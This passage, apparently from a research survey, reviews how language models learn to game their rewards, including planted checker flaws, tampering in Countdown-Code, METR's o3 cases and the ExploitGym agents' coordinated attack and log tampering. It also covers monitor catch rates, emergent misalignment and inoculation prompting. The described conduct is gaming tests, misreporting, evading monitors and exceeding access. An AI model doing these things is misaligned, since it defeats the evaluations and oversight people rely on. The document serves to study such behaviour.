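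How often the trigger was rewarded also mattered. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models didn't adopt it and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. The survey attributes the harmless result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true reward and doesn't depend on how often the trigger is rewarded. A more likely explanation is that a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer earned 1. Using the word would still have raised the average reward at the start, when only about a fifth of answers were right, so the models presumably got better at arithmetic before the habit could spread.

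In another test, a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the checker were correct. The same flaw in the checker had reduced a different Qwen model's accuracy to nearly zero.

A checker with a lower error rate sometimes did more damage. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right number caused performance to plateau. When the researchers changed it to accept errors on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

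Models also found ways around a checker that rejected correct answers. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. The OLMo model still wrote in English but added repetitive text that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models recovered much of their accuracy because the reward still required a correct answer.

### Judges and tests with flaws nobody planted

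In some experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the policy found flaws that the checker already had. One group trained a policy on MATH problems, with a language model judging each answer right or wrong, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a policy discovers an exploit within a given time can depend partly on chance.

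When a policy was trained against another judge, 94% of its outputs became a single stock opening phrase. A policy also exploited a fixed program that checked logic puzzles. The program tested only whether the predicted labels were right, and from about step 250 the policy's reward diverged from its ability to work out the underlying rules.

Researchers built eight biases into judges to see which ones a policy would find. It exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to find those less connected with the task. It never found the other two. In a separate experiment, using a judge that reasons before deciding didn't solve the problem, because the policy learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge standing in for the intended reward.

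Some natural flaws stay harmless. In a study of short Python problems with incomplete tests, the missing tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 steps. The gaps probably differ from problem to problem, so wrong code that passes one set of tests would not help with the next, whereas an empty answer that a judge wrongly accepts can work on every question.

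### Loopholes that only some models found

In the game Countdown, players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a programming task in which the model could edit both the problem and the test that checked its answer. A model could pass by doing the arithmetic or by tampering with the problem or the test. The training reward depended on the test, and the researchers checked the arithmetic separately.

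Of the eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to tamper, both from the Qwen family. The other six got better at the game. These counts don't show how often the same model would tamper if its training were repeated.

The researchers then gave the six honest models some example solutions before reinforcement learning. The OpenAI model that wrote the examples had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers followed common practice and kept every example that passed the test, so about 190 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) contained cheating. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and reached rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly tampered.

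The examples therefore made it possible for models to use an exploit they had not found on their own. They also affected which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, almost always disabled the test. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to tamper without the examples changed the target number to match a sum it could already do.

In a further experiment with smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them dishonest. Models given a larger share of dishonest examples started tampering earlier. One Llama model ended with a tampering rate of about 80% regardless of the share, while two Qwen models tampered less often when only 5% of their examples were dishonest.

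A policy can also try an exploit, fail and return to it later. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its first attempts failed, and it went back to ordinary solutions before finding an exploit that worked. By the end, 99.9% of one model's answers were exploits, and it solved 1.2% of problems on the first attempt. The policy turned to exploits most readily when it had few other ways to earn a reward.

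Other researchers tried hard to produce reward hacking and largely failed. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and varied the settings, the mix of loopholes and the number of turns. The models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests missed.

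EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, GPT-OSS, both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the loopholes, but the Qwen model exploited fewer than 5%. Knowing that a model is capable of an exploit is therefore not enough to predict how often the model will use it during training.

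Several Qwen models hacked readily in the Countdown experiments, so these results don't mean that Qwen models as a group resist hacking. The variety of loopholes may explain some of the difference. In Countdown, one trick works on every problem, so each success makes the next one more likely. With 26 kinds of loophole, a success on one problem may not help with another.

### How rare an exploit can be

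Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a simple test of how an exploit's initial frequency affects how quickly training finds it. The company, which offers hosted model training, asked a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest. In each experiment, the company secretly rewarded one word and recorded how long it took to appear in half of the answers.

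If every training step multiplied the odds of using the word by the same factor, the time to reach half would be

log[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ log(factor)

where p is the initial frequency. A factor of 1.25 fits two of the more common words well, but the rare ones took much longer than it predicts:

| Rewarded word | Initial frequency | Steps predicted by a factor of 1.25 | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
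| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 19 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 24 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 26 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 29 | More than 100 |

Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. With 128 answers per step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps at first, so most steps could not reinforce it. Even so, it appeared in 47.7% of answers by step 100. The company concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rarity only delays an exploit. The experiment supports this for words the model sometimes uses, but not for behaviours that never appear during training. The frequency estimates are also rough. All those listed are multiples of one in 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared only once in the initial sample.

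Other experiments kept the secret word the same and changed how the model earned reward for the ordinary task, which was to follow rules about sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation. When the model was rewarded only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never did, the secret word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. When the only rule was one it always satisfied, this took 47 steps. When it had seven rules and earned a reward for each one it met, it could improve gradually, and the word took 77 steps to become as common. A model learns the exploit faster when the task is too hard or too easy, because improving at the task then offers little competing reward.

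Closing a loophole indirectly could backfire for the same reason. The company added a rule against using the letter "v", which ruled out the secret word, "silver". The rule also made it much harder to get a perfect score on the ordinary task, and the model adopted the forbidden word more readily than before.

### Predicting hacking before a run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before the full training run, when an exploit would take over. They define hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the signal. They recorded 325 runs on programming problems with one of two planted loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 combinations of settings and produced more than 19 million rollouts.

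SimHack, their simulator, doesn't represent the language model itself. For each training question, it keeps the probabilities that a rollout will solve the problem, exploit the loophole or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and works out how their rewards compare within each group. It then updates an offset, which is the change since the start in the log odds of a correct solution or an exploit, relative to doing neither. Leaving out some smoothing, the update is

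new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb

Here η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens the changes made so far, and b adds new ones. Both A and b depend on the rollouts just drawn, and the simulator learns this dependence from a few real training runs. A and b also let results on one question change the odds on others.

An invented question shows why an exploit can stay nearly invisible and then spread quickly. Suppose that at first 20% of rollouts are correct and 0.1% are exploits, and that later the offset for correct solutions is 1:

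| Offset for exploits | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 36% | 10% |
| 8 | 13% | 69% |

The offset for exploits rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but exploits become the majority of rollouts only with the last increase. The share of correct solutions falls even though their offset stays the same, because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight training plans. They then ran each plan ten times. On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Using five of the real runs to predict the median of the other five gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies even between runs of the same plan. SimHack was only slightly better than five real runs at estimating the point by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset.

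The 11.3% average error may slightly overstate SimHack's accuracy. Both methods had zero error on one plan, which used a lower learning rate. This would happen if none of that plan's runs reached onset, because the researchers recorded such runs as reaching it at the final step. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack is still clearly more accurate.

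In the real runs, more rollouts per question could make onset earlier, as expected from the arithmetic of larger groups. Ordering questions from easy to hard, as is common in training, also led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest this may be because the hard questions come together late in training, when correct solutions are scarce and exploits have less competition. Prime Intellect's results on very hard tasks fit this explanation.

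They also used SimHack to choose among question orders they had designed by hand. In real training, the four orders they chose reached onset 96.6% later on average than four standard ones, and yielded 4.7% more correct solutions before onset. Because the standard orders included the easy-first order and one that put the questions most prone to hacking first, the average doesn't show how much SimHack would help a developer who already shuffles the questions.

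### Does the initial rate predict onset?

Prime Intellect found that an exploit's initial frequency often predicts how soon it takes over. In their SimHack study, Deng and colleagues argue that the initial hacking rate does not determine when the onset of hacking occurs, and show that a policy that hacks more before training can reach onset later. These findings are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word in its main experiment, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training plans. Other conditions also mattered in Prime Intellect's experiments, where changing only how the ordinary task was scored moved the takeover of a single word from step 38 to step 77.

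An average exploit rate also doesn't show which questions the exploits appear on. Two policies might each use exploits in 1% of rollouts, one on questions it can already solve and the other on questions where all its other attempts fail. Training would reinforce the exploits much more strongly in the second case. SimHack still needs the initial exploit rates, but it uses a separate one for each question, along with the rate of correct solutions.

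A measured exploit rate of zero is weak evidence of safety. If a policy tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,024 rollouts will miss it about 90% of the time. In a training run with 256 rollouts per step, the same exploit would appear about once every 39 steps. The Countdown models that had seen a few dishonest examples also started with hacking rates near zero, yet some were tampering within 100 steps. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) proposes looking for an earlier sign, which is a learned ability to predict what the proxy will accept.

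### Small models and known loopholes

Most of these experiments used language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect of size is unclear. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took slightly longer to adopt the secret word than a 1-billion-parameter one. In the Countdown experiments, the models that tampered most after seeing dishonest examples were among the largest tested, although a Llama model of similar size was less affected. Pan's results are a reason not to assume that any of these trends continue in much larger models.

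Researchers who plant a loophole can count every exploit, but they also know what to look for. SimHack's reported accuracy comes from one loophole, and the runs it learned from used the same pool of questions and the same model family as the runs it predicted. SimHack needs examples of the exploit to learn how the behaviour spreads, so it cannot predict when a policy will find a loophole that nobody has noticed.

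The planted loopholes may also be easier to find than many real ones. EleutherAI put hints in its problem descriptions so that a model could in principle work out each exploit, and one of SimHack's two loopholes depended on a function named in the instructions. In longer tasks, an exploit may need several actions in the right order. If a policy had a 10% chance of taking each of four necessary steps, it would complete the exploit about once in 10,000 attempts, while a more capable policy with a 50% chance at each step would complete it about once in 16. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for such tasks, but no studies of how the checkers' errors affect training.

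## How often leading AI models exploit their tests

Outside researchers can rarely watch a leading model train, so they look for exploits in finished models, which are not rewarded for their test scores. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the non-profit evaluation group METR treats cheating on a test as evidence of what a model learned during training, when its scores were rewarded, because the tests probably resemble the training tasks.

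### Ways to catch a cheat

The most direct way to detect whether a model exploited its tests is to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. Transcripts are long, so another AI model usually reads them first and people check the ones it flags. Researchers can also run a model's code on tests that the model had no access to, or set a task that has no honest solution. For example, if a function should return 4 according to the instructions but the test passes only when it returns 5, any code that passes the test violates the instructions.

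For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), researchers planted loopholes in 89 coding environments, so software can detect the exploits without relying on an AI judge.

Reading transcripts can reveal failed attempts to cheat, but counting passes on impossible tasks reveals only successful ones. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs. The agents did honest work before exploiting anything, so a check of the starting files or the final answer would have missed the hacking. The ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score.

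### METR's study of o3

METR tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on two collections of software and AI research tasks. It found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, including every run of one RE-Bench task. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the answer that the scorer had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time.

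METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program there, though the tasks may also have been harder. Both rates come from a version of o3 that OpenAI had not yet released.

On RE-Bench, METR checked suspiciously high scores for signs of cheating. On HCAST, where scores are capped, it used an AI model to read the transcripts. To compare the two methods, METR applied both to runs of an older Claude model. It found three cheats by checking scores and four by using the AI model, including two found by both methods. If the methods miss cheats independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or 6, one more than the five METR found. These numbers are very small, but METR also warned that its counts could be significant underestimates.

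METR also tried adding instructions to one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

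METR counted a run as cheating if o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Each version had 20 runs, so the differences from the original amount to two or three runs and could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that these instructions didn't solve the problem on this task, but they aren't good evidence that asking for intended methods made it worse.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of these exploits. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" all ten times, though it reliably answered "yes" on some other tasks. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though it paid them more for higher scores.

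### Four benchmarks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. The models could edit the test files but had been told not to. On SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which uses shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% when one expected value was wrong.

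Instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. METR's prompts may have achieved so little because they forbade cheating without offering an alternative. When Zhong and colleagues let models hand an impossible SWE-bench task to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

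*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which could be solved honestly, and hid some of the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers directly into its code 0.7% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so 2.1% of the time. Claude Code also produced partial solutions that worked for many of the test cases on 20.7% of problems, which the researchers classed as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. On the other nine problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers, Codex wrote test answers into its code four times and Claude Code three times.

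Hidden tests detected exploits poorly in this study. Some partial solutions passed them, and some legitimate programs failed because they were slow or missed an unusual case. An AI judge did better, but there were only 12 confirmed cases to test it on.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts that could plausibly occur in real work. One task is to extract certain records from a large log. In one run, o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

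DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples, so the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. But all their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The rates correspond to 25 exploits for R1-Zero and 1 for V3, each out of 180 tasks, counting each task in a chain separately. Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

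*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 much larger programming tasks, up to writing an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every leading agent nearly always passed the visible tests. The gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines.

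Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected output for each test. But a program can also fail the hidden tests because the agent never got its parts to work together, which is bad engineering rather than cheating. So the gap measures how far visible tests overstate quality, and gives only a rough idea of how often agents exploit them deliberately.

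### Finding the published fix

Models can exploit benchmarks built from old bugs by looking up the fixes, which have already been published. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web.

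Cursor then removed the projects' history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The 14-point drop in Opus 4.8's score when retrieval was blocked understates how often the model retrieved fixes. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, it used one on about 55% of all the problems. At face value, the two results mean the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those problems without the fix.

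The drop may also have other causes. Blocking the web removes documentation that a programmer might properly consult. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If a test rejects correct code, copying the published fix may be the only way to pass. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model not to stop working.

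In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, with no internet access and every trace of the later fixes removed. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui's strictest category includes some searches that an honest engineer might make, such as listing the installed libraries, so searches aimed directly at a future fix are clearer evidence of cheating.

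### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make a capability measurement almost useless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

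| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so the choice of scoring rule can by itself determine whether these tasks fall within it.

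None of the rules establishes whether the model could have done the task honestly. Under its standard rule, METR assumes the model could not. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

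### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

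In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation, shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a software company's summary, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack. It gives their apparent motive as finding out how the scorer worked. On this account, the attack was a by-product of trying to pass a test. The summary also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on transcripts to detect cheating.

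Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. Rogero, citing OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, writes that the company's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI revoked the models' access and fixed the flaws they had used, but continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attacks followed soon after.

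Rogero concludes that training had reinforced cooperative searching for exploits. The order of events and the way reinforcement learning works both support this, but nobody has compared these agents with otherwise identical ones trained without access to that system. As a single case, the incident also shows how far agents can go to satisfy a scorer, but not how often they go that far.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

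The UK's AI Security Institute reviewed its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI saw no clear relation between capability and cheating, and other studies disagree:

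| Study | What it measured | Result for stronger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on impossible tasks | Generally higher, but lower for newer Claude models than for Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Gabor and colleagues | Reward hacking on a fixed set of problems | No significant trend over time; lower for newer Anthropic reasoning models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller |
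| Jain | Score lost when the fix was unavailable | Larger for newer Claude models, but not for GPT models |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests | No clear trend |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks measure cheating. A model that is better at programming will pass more of SpecBench's hidden tests even if it is no less likely to cheat. ImpossibleBench can instead favor weaker models, because a failed attempt to cheat gets the same score as no attempt.

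A benchmark's difficulty also affects the cheating rate it measures. Suppose an older model solves 60% of a benchmark honestly and cheats on half of the rest, for a cheating rate of 20%. If a newer model solves 90% honestly and cheats on four-fifths of the rest, its rate is only 8%, even though it cheats more often on the problems it can't solve honestly. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out that reward hacking is shifting to harder tasks. Thaman found that models with rates near zero on his standard tasks exploited harder versions more often, and the models in Gui's study rarely searched for answers on the easier problems.

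METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, also found more cheating on harder tasks, according to Rogero. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The same model's score had barely dropped when Cursor removed the published fixes, so a model's cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a rule that more capable models cheat more often. AISI thinks that training methods, including training meant to make models behave well, strongly influence how often models cheat. That would help explain why the trend differs between developers.

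The evidence that exploits are becoming more sophisticated is stronger, though it rests mostly on individual incidents. In 2025, o3 mainly interfered with the program that scored it. Rogero reports that in March 2026, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 working out which benchmark it was taking, then finding and decoding the answers online. This succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. By July, hundreds of agents were cooperating over several days. Like the early collections of anecdotes, these reports favour striking cases, so they show the most sophisticated exploits rather than typical ones. AISI points out that harm can grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

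### Trained habits and improvised exploits

A model may repeat a trick that earned rewards in training, or it may work out a new one during a test. The clearest examples of repeated tricks come from developers who can watch training happen. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes a training run in which its model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Other benchmarks showed no such improvement, and the company traced the jump to an exploit.

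Decoding the answer key looks more like improvisation, since few training tasks would require exactly those steps. But training can also reinforce a general habit of looking for ways around a task. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, in which human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

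Gui argues that the searches he recorded are a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. This could reasonably explain why different models used similar commands even when there was nothing to find. However, he observed the models only after training. They were also all trained on a lot of text about how programmers use these tools, and a capable model might search the same places without having been rewarded for it. Testing the explanation would require training matched models with and without the leaks.

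### What judges and planted loopholes miss

Researchers can test AI monitors on impossible tasks, because every pass on those tasks is a cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor with the SWE-bench catch rates flags 10% of runs, the true rate of cheating is about 15% to 24%, assuming no false alarms. Monitors may do even worse on kinds of cheating that nobody thought to test.

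Asking the model is less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Judges can also be unsure what counts as cheating. When o3 tried to read answers that weren't actually stored on the machine, METR counted the attempt as reward hacking.

Planting loopholes in a test makes exploitation easier to detect but gives little information about how often a model will encounter loopholes in ordinary work. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents exploited shortcuts in 57.1% of runs on artificial data-analysis tasks, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. *BAITBENCH* presents its rate as a lower bound on how often agents will take such shortcuts when they are available. It is doubtful that this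 bound applies to real projects, where shortcuts may be harder to find.

Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, though someone still has to judge them. In an August 2026 study cited by Rogero, the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. It found high rates of both in one collection of transcripts, nearly 2% of which contained behaviour that was flagrant or had serious consequences.

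## What models learn from being rewarded for exploits

Suppose training rewards a model for deleting a failing test. The model might learn only to delete failing tests, or it might learn a general habit of looking for ways around a task. It might also learn to work out what the grader (whatever scores its output) will reward, and to do that. All three produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour on new tasks. A model that has learned only to delete failing tests is harmless where there are no tests to delete, while one with the general habit will look for other loopholes. A model that follows the grader will behave well or badly depending on what it predicts the grader will reward.

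What a model learns from being rewarded for exploits probably depends on the model. In EleutherAI's experiments, the tendency to hack carried over to new coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

### From small exploits to sabotage

Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a sequence of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) summarises their finding as a spread from sycophancy to more egregious specification gaming. The most serious form was reward tampering, in which a model alters the function that computes its reward. The spread occurred in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

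In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which reported a much larger effect. They studied models that had learned to exploit their rewards in a realistic reinforcement learning setup. Rogero writes that learning to hack their rewards drastically increased the models' other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

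The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

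Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment, a term from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. They trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models showed almost no wider misbehaviour in the standard tests.

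The code was identical in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving users insecure code without telling them implies bad intentions, while supplying it on request doesn't. Training on examples of undisclosed insecure code may therefore make a model act more like a malicious assistant in general.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to exploits. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, for example by stating that it is fine to exploit the tests. The model still earns a reward for the exploit, but it is no longer disobeying anyone. The developer removes the instruction when deploying the model.

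Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this instruction reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their initial training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the instruction interrupts this association.

Permission could also help by reducing how much training has to change the model, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a model exploits its tests 1% of the time by default and 30% of the time when told that it may, and training raises either rate to 90%. Without permission, training has to raise the log odds of exploiting (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of exploiting and the chance of not exploiting) by 6.8, from −4.6 to 2.2. With permission, training has to raise them by only 3.0, because the instruction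 supplies the rest. If half of that 3.0 carries over to prompts without the instruction, the model will exploit its tests about 4% of the time in ordinary use, compared with 90% if it had trained without permission.

If the instruction had raised the starting rate only to 5%, the same calculation would leave a rate of about 12% in ordinary use. An instruction should therefore work better if the untrained model responds to it strongly. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested this in four settings. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly tended to inoculate against it better, with correlations ranging from 0.57, for both reward hacking and sycophancy, to 0.90. In the sycophancy setting, prompts that elicited no extra sycophancy didn't work, but three that elicited a lot of it also worked poorly.

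The exact wording of the prompt matters too. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that prompts mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented the wider effects of training on insecure code, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. They also found that the behaviour was still fairly easy to bring back, and that even the instruction "You write secure code" could do it.

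### Misbehaviour behind a cue

In the invented example, the model still exploits its tests 90% of the time when the instruction is present. Other prompts may have a similar effect if the model treats them like the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested for this by asking eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", first normally and then with a cue from the training data. The cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string for insecure code, and classroom wording similar to the training data for code requested for teaching.

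| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Adding harmless data made most of the misbehaviour undetectable with the standard questions but did not remove it. Training on harmless chats afterwards was much more effective, although a trace remained. The result in the last row qualifies the earlier finding that a legitimate request prevents emergent misalignment, but GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom wording.

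Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training changes a model's general tendencies and teaches it others tied to particular contexts. Inoculation, later safety training and mixing in harmless data all weaken the general tendencies, but those tied to particular contexts can survive.

Surprisingly, inoculation can turn the training instruction into a trigger. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. To inoculate the model, they repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models gave that answer at most 1% of the time. When the training instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%, far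 higher than without inoculation.

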